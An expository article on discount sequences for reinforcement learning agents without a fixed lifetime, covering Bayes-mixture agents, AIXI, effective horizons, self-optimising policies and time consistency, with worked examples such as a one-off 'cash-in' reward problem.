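# Discounting for reinforcement learning agents with no fixed lifetime, and when Bayesian agents become self-optimising

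## The agent, the environment and the sum of future rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents which learn by trial and error to collect rewards. The agent acts, its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards. This sum is finite if the agent runs for exactly a thousand steps, but it can be infinite if no last step is set. The usual solution is discounting, which multiplies each reward by a weight before summing, with weights that shrink fast enough to keep the total finite. The weights determine how far ahead the agent plans and how much immediate reward it will give up to learn about its environment.

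Most work in the field uses geometric discounting, in which each weight is a constant fraction of the one before. Marcus Hutter, and later Tor Lattimore, Jan Leike and others around him at the Australian National University, studied other weights, and environments much less tidy than those in textbooks.

### Acting in an unknown environment

At each time step t = 1, 2, 3, …, the agent takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t = (o_t, r_t), which consists of an observation o_t and a reward r_t. The history h_t contains all actions and percepts before step t. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), the agent's policy π assigns to each history a probability distribution over the next action, and an environment ν assigns to each history and action a probability distribution over the next percept. For a robot, the actions might be motor movements and the observations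 camera images, while a human supervisor supplies the reward.

Textbooks usually assume a Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. The agent can then treat the latest observation as the "state" and ignore earlier history. Without that assumption, an action at step 3 can change the rewards at step 3,000,000, and the agent has to take the full history into account.

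The setup also assumes that there are finitely many actions and percepts and that rewards lie in [0,1]. The limit on rewards is a minor restriction, since rescaling bounded rewards doesn't change the best policy. A stronger assumption is that the agent is separate from its environment and influences it only through its actions. Leike notes that this is accurate for a chess program but often false for agents in the real world, whose computers are part of the world they act on.

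Had the designer known the true environment μ, finding the best policy would be a matter of computation. The theory deals with the case where μ is unknown but belongs to a known class M of environments, finite or countably infinite. The agent gives each environment ν in M a prior weight w_ν above 0, and the weights sum to 1. The Bayes mixture ξ is the weighted average of them all:

ξ(e_1 … e_t | a_1 … a_t) = Σ_ν w_ν · ν(e_1 … e_t | a_1 … a_t).

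This mixture is itself an environment in the sense above, because it gives a probability for every next percept. After each percept the agent revises its weights by Bayes's rule. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, write the step as an assignment:

w_ν ← w_ν · ν(e_t | h_t, a_t) / ξ(e_t | h_t, a_t).

An environment's weight rises if it assigned the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, falls if it assigned a lower one, and otherwise stays the same. The updated weights are the posterior weights.

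An agent faces a box with a button. Three candidate environments differ only in how often a press gives a reward of 1. The agent presses twice and gets a reward only the first time.

| Environment | Chance that a press pays | Prior weight | After the payout | After the blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ν_1 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.474 | 0.130 |
| ν_2 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.395 | 0.543 |
| ν_3 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.132 | 0.326 |
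| Mixture ξ | | 0.38 | 0.637 | 0.422 |

The bottom row gives the mixture's probability that the next press pays out. It starts at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.38, so the payout multiplies the weight of ν_1 by 0.9/0.38, raising it from 0.20 to 0.474. If the agent doesn't press the button, and an untouched box does nothing in all three environments, then every ratio in the update is 1. The weights stay the same, so the agent learns nothing about the button however long it waits.

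The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest value (defined below) in the mixture ξ. To compute it, one alternates between maximising over the agent's next action and averaging over the percepts that might follow, at each future step. The average includes percepts that would shift the mixture's weights, so the plan accounts for what the agent would learn from them. An action with poor immediate prospects can therefore be worth taking for the information it provides. Leike warns against assuming that this policy only exploits what it knows, because it explores whenever exploring has the higher value under ξ, though this may still be too seldom to learn μ.

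In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter observes that letting M contain all environments leads at best to negative results, and suggests restricting it to those whose probabilities a computer can calculate, or at least approximate. Following Occam's razor, he sets the prior weight of ν in proportion to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν, so each extra bit halves the weight. The Bayes-optimal agent for this class and prior is AIXI. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and its behaviour depends on the programming language used to measure K. It serves as a theoretical model of an agent that assumes almost nothing about its world.

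### Why a plain sum fails

The most direct goal would be to maximise the unweighted sum r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + …, but this sum cannot distinguish between policies whose total reward grows without limit. Suppose that one policy earns 1 at every step and another earns 1 at every hundredth step. Both sums are infinite, even though the first policy earns about a hundred times as much over any long stretch.

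Stopping the sum at some step m makes the total finite, but m is often unknown because people tend to decide how long to run a system by watching how well it performs. Letting m go to infinity removes the need to know it, but can lead to a poor policy. Hutter (2006) gives an example in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*. An agent has two actions, a and b. Action a gives no reward. The first time the agent takes b, at step k, it receives a reward of (k − 1)/k, and it receives nothing afterwards. Taking b at step 10 yields 0.9, and at step 100 it yields 0.99. With a lifetime of m steps, the best plan is to wait until step m to take b. As m grows, the agent waits longer, and in the limit it never takes b and receives zero, although it could have had a reward as close to 1 as one likes.

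Using average reward does not help in this case, because a single reward divided by m approaches zero as m grows, so every policy has an average of zero. More generally, good or bad behaviour over any finite initial period does not affect the long-run average, and in some environments the limit does not exist.

Another approach keeps the plain sum and allows only environments whose rewards fade over time. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, credit it to Shane Legg and Hutter and find it elegant, because an environment can represent richer preferences about timing than any list of weights. However, the designer loses explicit control over how short-sighted the agent is. The approach also excludes environments as simple as the box above, which keeps giving rewards for as long as the agent presses.

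### Weights, values and horizons

A discount sequence (γ_t) gives each time step a non-negative weight, and the sum of all the weights is finite. The tail sum

Γ_t = γ_t + γ_{t+1} + γ_{t+2} + …

is the weight that remains from step t on. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, also require Γ_t to be positive at every t, so that the agent never reaches a step after which nothing counts. A fixed lifetime, with weight 1 up to step m and 0 afterwards, breaks that requirement on purpose.

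The weight on a reward depends on the time step at which the reward arrives, so a reward at step 500 has weight γ_500 whether the agent considers it from step 1 or from step 499. A scheme that based weights on the delay instead, restarting the sequence at every step, would produce different behaviour.

The discounted value of policy π in environment ν, after history h_t, is

V^π_ν(h_t) = (1/Γ_t) · E[γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + … | h_t],

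where E is the expectation when π acts in ν from h_t onwards. Write V^∗_ν(h_t) for the highest value that any policy reaches from there. Under the assumptions above some policy always attains it. Since the weights γ_k/Γ_t for k = t, t+1, … sum to 1, the value is a weighted average of future rewards and lies in [0,1] at every age. An agent that earns 0.7 at every step has value 0.7 at step 1 and at step one million.

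Without the division by Γ_t, limits in t could not distinguish good policies from bad ones. The undivided sum is at most Γ_t, which goes to zero because it is the tail of a convergent series. The undivided value of every policy therefore goes to zero in every environment, and so does the gap between the best policy and the worst. For example, the quadratic discount γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)) has a tail sum of exactly 1/t. If one policy always earns 1 and another always earns 0, the undivided gap between them is 0.1 at step 10 and 0.001 at step 1,000, and it converges to zero even though the second policy never earns anything. With the division, the gap is 1 at every step.

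Dividing by Γ_t also does not change what the agent does. At step t the agent compares policies from the same history, and Γ_t is the same positive number for all of them. Dividing their totals by it keeps them in the same order, so the same policy remains best.

Splitting off the first reward gives a recursion:

V^π_ν(h_t) = E[(γ_t/Γ_t) · r_t + (Γ_{t+1}/Γ_t) · V^π_ν(h_{t+1}) | h_t].

The two coefficients add up to 1. The first, γ_t/Γ_t, is the weight of the next reward in the present value, and its inverse, Γ_t/γ_t, is the quasi-horizon. Under the quadratic discount the quasi-horizon is t + 1, so the next reward has a weight of 1/10 at step 9 and 1/100 at step 99. An agent with a long quasi-horizon can use a step to experiment and lose little value.

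The effective horizon answers the more direct question of how far ahead the agent has to look. It is the smallest number of steps after which at most a share ε of the remaining weight is left:

H_t(ε) = min{h : Γ_{t+h}/Γ_t ≤ ε},

with ε = 1/2 unless stated otherwise. Under the quadratic discount Γ_{t+h}/Γ_t equals t/(t+h), which reaches one half at h = t. At step 1,000 the next thousand steps therefore hold half of all the weight that remains. Geometric weights give the same horizon at every age. As Leike shows, two policies that act alike for the next H_t(ε) steps differ in value by at most ε in any environment, so a planner can stop there and know the largest error it risks.

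For weights that never increase, the effective horizon is at least half the quasi-horizon. The first h steps from time t carry at most h·γ_t of weight, so covering half of Γ_t takes at least Γ_t/(2γ_t) steps. Lattimore and Hutter define H_t(p) by the share of weight covered, so their H_t(1/4) corresponds, to within one step, to H_t(3/4) under the definition above.

### Doing as well as an agent that knew

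An agent that starts in ignorance must lose something while it learns. The most one can ask is that the loss should die out, or, as Hutter puts the aim, that the learner should in the long run perform as well as the optimal agent that knew the environment in advance. A policy π is self-optimising for the class M if, for every environment μ in M,

V^∗_μ(h_t) − V^π_μ(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞,

with probability 1 over the percepts that μ generates, and whatever actions make up the history. The last condition is demanding. The policy must do well from histories that some other policy produced, including a very foolish one.

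The term "self-optimising" comes from adaptive control, the branch of engineering that studies controllers that adjust themselves to a system whose parameters are unknown. Praly, Lin and Kumar (1987) apply it to a family of controllers from 1981 whose mean squared tracking error equalled the minimum attainable with knowledge of the true system from the start. Hutter adopted the term in 2002, citing Kumar and Varaiya's 1986 textbook on stochastic systems, and extended it from particular kinds of system to arbitrary classes of environments.

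An agent can learn to predict its own rewards correctly and still not meet the definition. Leike proves that, for every countable class containing μ and any policy π acting in μ, the mixture's forecast of π's value converges to the true value with probability 1. The agent may still be wrong about the rewards it would have received from other actions. If it gave up on the button after a few presses without reward, it now correctly forecasts that it will receive nothing, and it may never find out that the button gives a reward nine times in ten.

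The definition is also lenient about irreversible mistakes, because both values in the formula start from the same history. The informed agent therefore inherits the consequences of whatever the learner has already done. If the learner has walked into an inescapable trap, the best attainable value is low too, and the gap is zero. Lattimore and Hutter regard this leniency as apparently unavoidable when learning in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

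Someone who wants a self-optimising agent therefore has to choose the weights γ_t carefully, since they determine whether exploring is ever worth the reward the agent gives up to do it. The weights don't help if the agent abandons its plans partway, so one must also check that it is consistent. At step 100, for example, it should still prefer what it planned for that step at the start. Finally, the class M must have a self-optimising policy, which some classes do not.

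## The main weighting schemes and the planning horizon each implies

The cash-in problem described above shows how the weights affect behaviour. The agent may collect a reward of (k − 1)/k once, at a step k of its choice. An agent that plans from step 1 with discount sequence (γ_t) picks the k that maximises γ_k · (k − 1)/k.

If the agent waits one step longer, the reward rises to k/(k + 1) and its weight changes from γ_k to γ_{k+1}. Comparing the two products shows that the extra step pays exactly when

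γ_{k+1}/γ_k > 1 − 1/k².

At k = 2 the right-hand side is 0.75, so the agent waits if the next weight is more than three quarters of the current one. At k = 10 the threshold is 0.99, and at k = 100 it is 0.9999.

If all the weights are positive and their sum is finite, the agent eventually cashes in. The product is positive at k = 2 and is never more than γ_k, which goes to zero. Only finitely many steps can therefore have a product as large as the one at k = 2, and the maximum is at one of them.

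### Fixed lifetimes and moving windows

For a fixed lifetime of m steps,

γ_t = 1 for t ≤ m and 0 afterwards, Γ_t = m − t + 1 for t ≤ m.

The tail sum at step t is the number of steps left, m − t + 1. After h more steps it falls to m − t + 1 − h, which is at most half its earlier value once h ≥ (m − t + 1)/2. The effective horizon is therefore half the remaining life, rounded up. In a lifetime of 100 steps, the horizon is 50 steps at the start and 5 steps at step 91.

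All the weights up to step 100 are equal, so on the cash-in problem the agent looks for the largest reward. It waits until step 100 and gets 0.99.

A fixed lifetime requires the designer to know m. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, his long exposition of AIXI, Hutter agrees that a fixed lifetime is the correct weighting when m is known, but objects that m usually isn't known. He adds that people often don't want to delay a good result for a marginal gain. The agent above could have had 0.98 at step 50, but it waits another fifty steps to gain 0.01. Lattimore and Hutter point out that a fixed lifetime also rules out any statement about the agent's long-run behaviour, because the weights end at step m.

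A moving window needs no final step. At step t the agent gives weight 1 to the rewards at steps t, …, t + h − 1 and ignores the rest, so the total weight is h at every age and the effective horizon is h/2, rounded up. The designer fixes h instead of m. The main advantage is that planning takes little computation, since the search never has to go deeper than h steps. Chess programs often work this way and add a heuristic score for the position at which the search stops.

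On the cash-in problem, an agent with a window of 2 never collects a reward. At step 2 it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at step 3, and waits. At step 3 it compares 2/3 with 3/4, and waits again. It keeps waiting because the reward for cashing in at the next step, t/(t + 1), is always larger than the reward for cashing in now, (t − 1)/t. Longer windows fail in the same way, because the last step in the window always offers the largest reward. An agent with a window of 1 does better and earns 1/2 in total, assuming it waits at step 1, where both actions give zero. At step 2 it compares 1/2 for cashing in with nothing for waiting, and cashes in.

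Letting the window grow doesn't solve the problem. In a footnote to *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies*, Hutter warns that a dynamic horizon such as m = k², under which the agent at step k counts rewards up to step k², can produce policies that perform very poorly, and he cites his 2000 report for the discussion. In the cash-in problem, for example, an agent with this horizon never stops waiting. At step 2 it looks as far as step 4 and plans to wait for 3/4. At step 3 it looks as far as step 9 and plans to wait for 8/9, and at step 10 it is waiting for 0.99.

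A window as long as the agent's age, reaching from step k to step 2k − 1, has the same fault from step 2 onwards. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) presents a window proportional to age as qualitatively the same as power weights. This is fair as a description of how far ahead the agent looks but misleading about what it does, since an agent with power weights collects its reward almost at once.

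### Letting the lifetime go to infinity

A designer who doesn't know the lifetime m might try to take the limit of the agent's choices as m grows. The 2000 report gives a construction that always works if there are finitely many actions. For a given step, the construction collects every action that is optimal for some lifetime of at least m. As m increases, this set can only shrink, and it is never empty, so at least one action stays in it however large m gets. The agent takes such an action. In effect, γ_t = 1 for all t, the tail sum and the horizon are both infinite, and the designer has no parameter to set. Hutter calls the resulting model mathematically elegant, then explains why it fails.

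This limit produces the cash-in agent described earlier, which waits for ever. Hutter gives his own example in these texts, "Immortal agents are lazy", in which an agent may take l days of holiday after every √l consecutive days of work. Each day of holiday gives a reward of 1, and work gives none. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and then rest for 100, for a total reward of 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would give about 73. In general, an agent with a lifetime of m days works for s days and rests for s², where s + s² = m, so the rewarded share of its life approaches 1 as m grows. But s grows as well, and in the limit the agent never takes a holiday. This limiting policy has a long-run average reward of zero, while the simple alternation averages two thirds. That makes the example harder to dismiss as a quirk than the cash-in problem,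 where every policy averages zero.

The 2000 report raises another doubt about very long horizons. Hutter had shown that the predictions of the mixture ξ approach those of the true environment only over horizons much shorter than the agent's age, and an infinite horizon never satisfies that condition. He guessed that errors in distant predictions would act like random disturbances whose influence fades. Leike's convergence theorem, described earlier, has since removed the doubt about the value of the policy the agent actually follows, for any summable discount. The theorem does not address the laziness problem, which arises even when the agent knows its environment perfectly.

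In 2000 Hutter suggested that a simple, enormous lifetime such as m = 2^(2^16) might be good enough. The choice of horizon might then matter only marginally, he thought, though it might also turn out to be a central topic. His December 2000 paper, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, repeats this doubt and adds that a large enough horizon, or a general enough prior, would remove most if not all of the difficulties in balancing exploration against exploitation. The cash-in problem is a reason for caution, because an agent with such a lifetime waits for the last step, whose number has almost 20,000 digits, so for any practical purpose it is as lazy as an immortal agent.

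### Geometric weights

Geometric discounting uses

γ_t = γ^t, Γ_t = γ^t/(1 − γ), with γ between 0 and 1.

The ratio Γ_{t+h}/Γ_t equals γ^h, because the factor γ^t cancels. It is at most ε once h ≥ ln(1/ε)/ln(1/γ), so the half-weight horizon is ln 2/ln(1/γ), rounded up. For γ = 0.95 this is 0.693/0.0513 = 13.5, or 14 steps, at every age. For γ = 0.99 it is 69 steps and for γ = 0.999 it is 693. (The introduction to *General Discounting versus Average Reward* gives the horizon as ln(1/γ), which is a slip. The table in the same paper has the right formula.)

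The following table works through the cash-in problem for γ = 0.95 and for the quadratic discount, which comes next.

| Step k | Reward (k − 1)/k | Weight 0.95^k | Product | Weight 1/(k(k+1)) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.950 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.903 | 0.451 | 0.167 | **0.083** |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.857 | 0.572 | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.815 | 0.611 | 0.050 | 0.038 |
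| 5 | 0.800 | 0.774 | **0.619** | 0.033 | 0.027 |
| 6 | 0.833 | 0.735 | 0.613 | 0.024 | 0.020 |

The geometric agent collects 0.8 at step 5. Successive weights have the ratio γ, so waiting at step k is better as long as γ > 1 − 1/k², or k < 1/√(1 − γ). For γ = 0.95 this bound is 4.47, so the agent stops waiting at step 5. For γ = 0.999 it is 31.6, so the agent collects 31/32 ≈ 0.97 at step 32. The bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so in that limit the agent waits for ever. Hutter notes more generally that letting γ go to 1 is prone to the same problems as letting the lifetime go to infinity.

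Most of the field uses geometric discounting, for good reasons. If the agent survives each step with probability γ, its expected undiscounted reward is a geometric sum, which gives the weights a natural meaning. The weights also model a fixed interest rate and make the mathematics easy. Measuring time from a later step multiplies every weight by the same constant, so the agent's choices don't change.

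Hutter argued in the December 2000 paper that geometric discounting solves the mathematical problem of an infinite sum but is "no real solution", because it introduces an effective horizon that somebody has to choose. Hutter wrote in 2006 that for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. A horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess.

In the holiday example, an agent with γ = 0.95 does best, among schedules that repeat one fixed cycle, by working for 5 days and resting for 25, which gives it a reward on five days out of six. Longer cycles would give it a reward on a larger share of days, but the agent never moves to them, however old it gets, because five days of work without reward already take up a large part of its planning horizon.

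### Power weights

Under a power discount,

γ_t = t^(−1−a), Γ_t ≈ t^(−a)/a, with a above 0.

The tail sum comes from replacing the sum by an integral, and the approximation improves as t grows. The ratio Γ_{t+h}/Γ_t is then about (t/(t + h))^a. Setting this equal to ε and solving for h gives

H_t(ε) ≈ (ε^(−1/a) − 1) · t,

so the half-weight horizon is (2^(1/a) − 1) · t. It is proportional to the agent's age, and the exponent a sets the proportion. With a = 2 the agent looks ahead by about 0.41 times its age, with a = 1 by once its age, and with a = 1/2 by three times its age. With a = 0.1 the factor is 1,023.

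The quadratic discount γ_t = 1/(t(t + 1)) is close to the case a = 1, and its tail sum can be computed exactly. Each weight equals 1/t − 1/(t + 1), so everything in the tail sum cancels except the first term, 1/t. This gives the exact values stated earlier, 1/t for the tail sum and t for the half-weight horizon.

In the cash-in problem, the quadratic agent collects a reward of 0.5 at step 2. The ratio of successive weights is k/(k + 2), which is 0.5 at k = 2, below the threshold of 0.75.

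A smaller exponent doesn't make the agent more patient here. The ratio of successive power weights is always below k/(k + 1), which is below 1 − 1/k² from k = 2 onwards. Every power agent therefore cashes in at step 2, even one with a = 0.1, whose half-weight horizon at that step is well over a thousand steps. Its horizon is long because the weights have a long, thin tail. Thousands of later rewards together can outweigh an early one, but no single later reward can, and the agent can collect only one reward in the cash-in problem. The effective horizon thus measures how far ahead a steady stream of rewards still matters, and is a poor guide to how long an agent will wait for a single reward.

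A quadratic agent's choice also depends on its age. Suppose it gets the same offer after living for 1,000 steps, so that the j-th step of the offer is step 1,000 + j of its life. Successive weights now have the ratio (1,000 + j)/(1,002 + j), and waiting is better as long as 2j² < j + 1,002, which holds up to j = 22. The older agent therefore collects at the 23rd step of the offer and receives 22/23 ≈ 0.96. A geometric agent of the same age with γ = 0.95 would still take 0.8 at the fifth step.

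### Between geometric and power, and beyond power

A designer who wants the horizon to grow, but more slowly than age, can use the subgeometric weights

γ_t = exp(−√t)/√t, Γ_t ≈ 2·exp(−√t).

The integral of exp(−√x)/√x from t onward is 2·exp(−√t), so at age t half the remaining weight is left after h steps, where √(t + h) = √t + ln 2. This gives h ≈ 1.39·√t + 0.48, so the horizon is about 14 steps at age 100 and 139 at age 10,000. On the cash-in problem, the products of weight and reward for k = 2, 3 and 4 are 0.086, 0.068 and 0.051, so a new agent collects 0.5 at step 2. An agent of age 1,000 would wait until the eighth step of the offer and collect 0.88.

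The only number in the formula is the exponent 1/2 inside the exponential, and the designer could have chosen another. Planning takes much less computation with these weights than with power weights, because an agent one million steps old looks about 1,400 steps ahead instead of a million. However, the agent takes a long time to become farsighted.

Near-harmonic weights go the other way:

γ_t = 1/(t ln² t), Γ_t ≈ 1/ln t, for t ≥ 2.

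The name comes from the harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, whose sum is infinite. The sum is still infinite if each term is divided by ln t, but finite if each is divided by ln² t, so these weights decay almost as slowly as summable weights can. The half-weight condition is ln t/ln(t + h) = 1/2, or t + h = t². The horizon is about 9,900 steps at age 100 and about 100 million at age 10,000.

This agent looks roughly as far ahead as the one in Hutter's warning about m = k². It still cashes in at step 2 for 0.5, and at age 1,000 it would wait until the 29th step of the offer and collect 0.97. The agent with the growing window therefore fails because it gives the same future step a different relative weight each time it plans, not because of the length of its horizon.

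Near-harmonic weights involve choices too. The formula is undefined at t = 1, where ln t is zero, so the designer sets the first weight by hand. The designer can also replace the exponent 2 on the logarithm with 1 + b, for any b > 0, and the horizon then grows like t raised to the power 2^(1/b). With b = 1/2, it grows like t⁴.

A designer who invents a new sequence can often tell whether its horizon grows without calculating it. Hutter shows in the 2006 paper that if γ_{t+1}/γ_t goes to 1, then the quasi-horizon Γ_t/γ_t grows without limit. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that from some step on each weight is at least 1 − δ times the one before. Then

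Γ_t ≥ γ_t · (1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + …) = γ_t/δ,

so the quasi-horizon is at least 1/δ, and δ can be as small as one likes if one starts late enough. By the earlier inequality between the two horizons, the effective horizon then grows as well if the weights never increase. Subgeometric, power and near-harmonic weights all pass this test, and geometric weights fail it.

The horizon can grow without bound even if the weights fail this test. In Hutter's counterexample, the weight is 4^(−n) for all time steps from 2^(n−1) + 1 to 2^n. The weight drops to a quarter after every power of two, so the ratio of successive weights doesn't go to 1. But each stretch of constant weight is twice as long as the one before, and γ_t/Γ_t is at most 2^(1−n). This goes to zero, so the horizon is unbounded.

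### Weights based on program length

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* proposes a discount that falls more slowly still:

γ_t = 2^(−K(t)),

where K(t) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the number t. Hutter calls it the universal discount. The programs are written so that none of them is the beginning of another, and for such a set the sum of 2^(−length) is at most 1. The weights are therefore summable. There is no usable formula for Γ_t, because no program can compute K.

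The universal discount gives step t a weight of at most 1/t for most t, and at least a constant times 1/(t log² t) for every t, so Hutter compares it with a near-harmonic discount. The two differ at numbers that have short descriptions. A program for 2^1000 needs only a few dozen bits in most languages, whereas most numbers of that size need about a thousand. An agent with these weights would therefore care far more about a reward at step 2^1000 than about the same reward at a typical step nearby.

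Hutter states that the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. A short argument proves the weaker claim that no computable function bounds it at every age. Suppose a computable function f were such a bound, so that at most half of the weight remaining at step t is left at step t + f(t). Start at step 1 and make n such jumps. The tail sum at the landing point is then at most 2^(−n). But a short program can compute the landing point from n, so the weight at that point is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)), which is at least a constant times 1/(n log² n). For large n this is far more than 2^(−n), which is impossible because the tail sum includes that weight.

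In the cash-in problem, the agent collects at some finite step because the weights are positive and summable. The step it picks depends on the programming language used to measure K.

Hutter favours this discount in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* because it can reproduce the effect of the others. Any computable summable discount is at most a constant times 2^(−K(t)), so a designer who wants the agent to behave as if it discounted geometrically can scale the rewards down until their products with the universal weights are proportional to geometrically discounted rewards. The reverse doesn't work, because making a short-sighted agent farsighted would require rewards that grow beyond 1. The argument is attractive for defining one ideal agent with as few arbitrary choices as possible, but it is of little use for building one, because the scaling requires K(t), which is uncomputable, like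 AIXI itself.

### No discount, with the limit in the environment

The last approach, proposed by Legg and Hutter in 2007, drops the weights and instead bounds the total reward an environment can give. With γ_t = 1 for every t, the tail sum is infinite, so the definitions of discounted value and effective horizon don't apply. How far ahead the agent plans then depends on its environment. It has little to gain from looking more than ten steps ahead if rewards halve at every step, but it will plan for rewards beyond step one million if it can still earn most of the total after that point.

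A bound on total reward doesn't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. In the cash-in problem the total is always less than 1, but an undiscounted agent always does better by collecting one step later, so it has no best step. Lattimore and Hutter say that an optimal policy exists if, for each policy, the expected reward still to come goes to zero as time passes. Taken literally, this condition holds in the cash-in problem, because a policy that collects at step k gets nothing afterwards and a policy that never collects gets nothing at all. For the guarantee to hold, the upper limit on the reward the agent could still obtain has to go to zero, and here it stays at 1 however long the agent waits. If the environment multiplies the payment by 0.95^k, the agent does best by collecting at step 5, but the designer has then reintroduced a geometric discount through the reward.

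The forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* objects to any bound on total future reward, whether from the weights or the environment, on the grounds that the bound doesn't reflect reality and could be wrong in a way that matters infinitely. It suggests restating the theory in terms of utility functions. The objection is fair if the weights are read as a claim about what is valuable. But anyone who uses them to get a well-defined agent needs such a bound, because without one the agent may have no best policy or may never act.

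### The horizons compared

The next table gives half-weight horizons at two ages and the step of the offer at which each agent cashes in. The last column is for an offer that opens when the agent is 1,000 steps old.

| Scheme | Horizon at age 100 | Horizon at age 10,000 | Cashes in, new agent | Cashes in, age 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime, m = 20,000 | 9,951 | 5,001 | step 20,000, for 0.99995 | step 19,000, for 0.99995 |
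| Moving window of 20 | 10 | 10 | never | never |
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 14 | 14 | step 5, for 0.80 | step 5, for 0.80 |
| Subgeometric | about 14 | about 139 | step 2, for 0.50 | step 8, for 0.88 |
| Quadratic | 100 | 10,000 | step 2, for 0.50 | step 23, for 0.96 |
| Power, a = 1/2 | about 300 | about 30,000 | step 2, for 0.50 | step 27, for 0.96 |
| Near-harmonic | about 9,900 | about 100 million | step 2, for 0.50 | step 29, for 0.97 |

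Geometric and subgeometric weights give nearly the same horizon at age 100, so a short experiment might not distinguish them. By age 10,000, the subgeometric agent's horizon is ten times as long as the geometric agent's.

The half-weight horizon also doesn't show how long the tails are. To cover 99% of the remaining weight, the geometric agent has to look 90 steps ahead at any age, about six and a half times its half-weight horizon. For the quadratic agent, H_t(ε) is t(1/ε − 1), so at age 100 it has to look 9,900 steps ahead, or 99 times its half-weight horizon. Under near-harmonic weights, an agent of the same age has to look about 100^100 steps ahead. Planning by searching ahead until the possible error is small therefore takes a great deal of computation under the slower discounts.

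### The case for a horizon that grows with age

Hutter's main argument for power discounting is that the designer doesn't have to choose a time scale. A fixed lifetime requires a number of steps, m, and a geometric discount requires another, 1/(1 − γ). When the task is unknown, there may be no good reason to prefer 1,000 steps to 10,000. Under a power discount, the ratio γ_{2t}/γ_t is 2^(−1−a) for every t, so no particular number of steps is special.

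If an engineer speeds up a robot's control loop from one step per second to ten, they have to replace γ with its tenth root to keep the same horizon in seconds under geometric discounting. Under a power discount, the exponent can stay the same. The robot's age in steps and its horizon in steps are both ten times larger at every moment, so the horizon in seconds doesn't change.

Hutter also argues that an agent should plan further ahead as it gains experience. After only ten steps it has little basis for planning a million steps ahead, but after a million it may have a good one. He compares this with people, suggesting that someone aged k years usually doesn't plan for more than perhaps the next k years. The comparison works for a child of five or an adult of thirty but fails for a person of eighty, because people have a limited lifetime and the agent doesn't.

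In the 2006 paper Hutter recommends the quadratic discount. He was less certain in 2000, when he wrote that a horizon proportional to age might serve all practical needs, but that as a theorist he felt uncomfortable limiting the agent's foresight from the beginning. He repeats this reservation in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, where he prefers the universal discount, 2^(−K(t)). The two recommendations don't conflict if one reads the quadratic discount as advice for agents that someone might build and the universal discount as part of the definition of an ideal agent.

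There are three objections to power discounting. The first is that the exponent is still a choice. Hutter noted this in 2000, remarking that the ratio of horizon to age has to stay of order one because any other number would need its own justification. An exponent of a = 0.1 gives a horizon about a thousand times the agent's age, and the argument from time scales does not favour a = 1 over a = 0.1. The choice matters less than it does for geometric discounting, though, because a bad ratio gets no worse as the agent ages, while a fixed horizon of 14 steps keeps shrinking relative to the agent's age.

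A more serious problem is that the weights depend on when the clock started. Suppose a robot trains in simulation for a million steps before it enters a factory. Its horizon on the first day there is a million steps if the clock keeps running but a single step if somebody resets it, although the robot knows as much in either case. The designer can start the clock at s, which gives the weights 1/((t + s)(t + s + 1)) and a horizon of t + s. But somebody then has to choose s in advance, and power discounting was supposed to avoid such a choice. Unlike these weights, geometric weights depend on the clock's unit but not on its starting point.

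Finally, a young agent is short-sighted. At step 1 the quadratic discount gives half of all the weight to the first reward and another sixth to the second, so the agent in the cash-in problem settles for 0.5 when a few more steps would have brought 0.8. The loss is permanent because the offer comes only once. A smaller exponent spreads the weight over a longer future but, as shown above, doesn't change the decision. Starting the clock at 1,000 does change it and raises the reward to 0.96.

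The last two objections matter much less for an agent that will run for a long time and can recover from early mistakes, because an offset in the clock has less effect as t grows. They matter more if the agent will run for only a few thousand steps or can't undo its first decisions. In those cases, a designer who has a rough idea of the lifetime is better off using it, either as m or as a starting value for the clock.

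## Checking that the agent keeps to its own plans

An agent makes a plan at step 1 and can plan again at every later step. Its plan is a policy, so it already includes a response to each percept the agent might receive, and an agent that acts on new information may still be following it. The agent breaks the plan if it reaches a history it had foreseen and now prefers a different action from the one it planned. This can happen even if the agent calculates correctly, because it may now weigh the remaining steps differently.

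### Delay and date

The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, distinguished two reasons for discounting. The weight he gives to drinking champagne next September 26 may depend on how far away that day is, or on the date itself, which is his birthday. The weight can change as the day approaches if it depends on the distance, but it stays the same if it depends only on the date.

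An agent at step k gives weight d^k_t to a reward at step t. Under a sliding discount, this weight depends only on the delay t − k. Under a calendar discount, it depends only on t, so d^k_t = γ_t for every k, as in the definition of discounted value above.

Lattimore and Hutter mention that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Economists often explain such reversals by hyperbolic discounting, a sliding discount whose simplest form gives a reward the weight 1/(1 + delay in days). Thirty days before the first payment, the two payments are worth 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44, so an agent with this discount plans to wait for the larger one. On the day of the first payment they are worth 100 and 55, so the agent takes the 100. Its preference switches nine days before the first payment, when both are worth 10.

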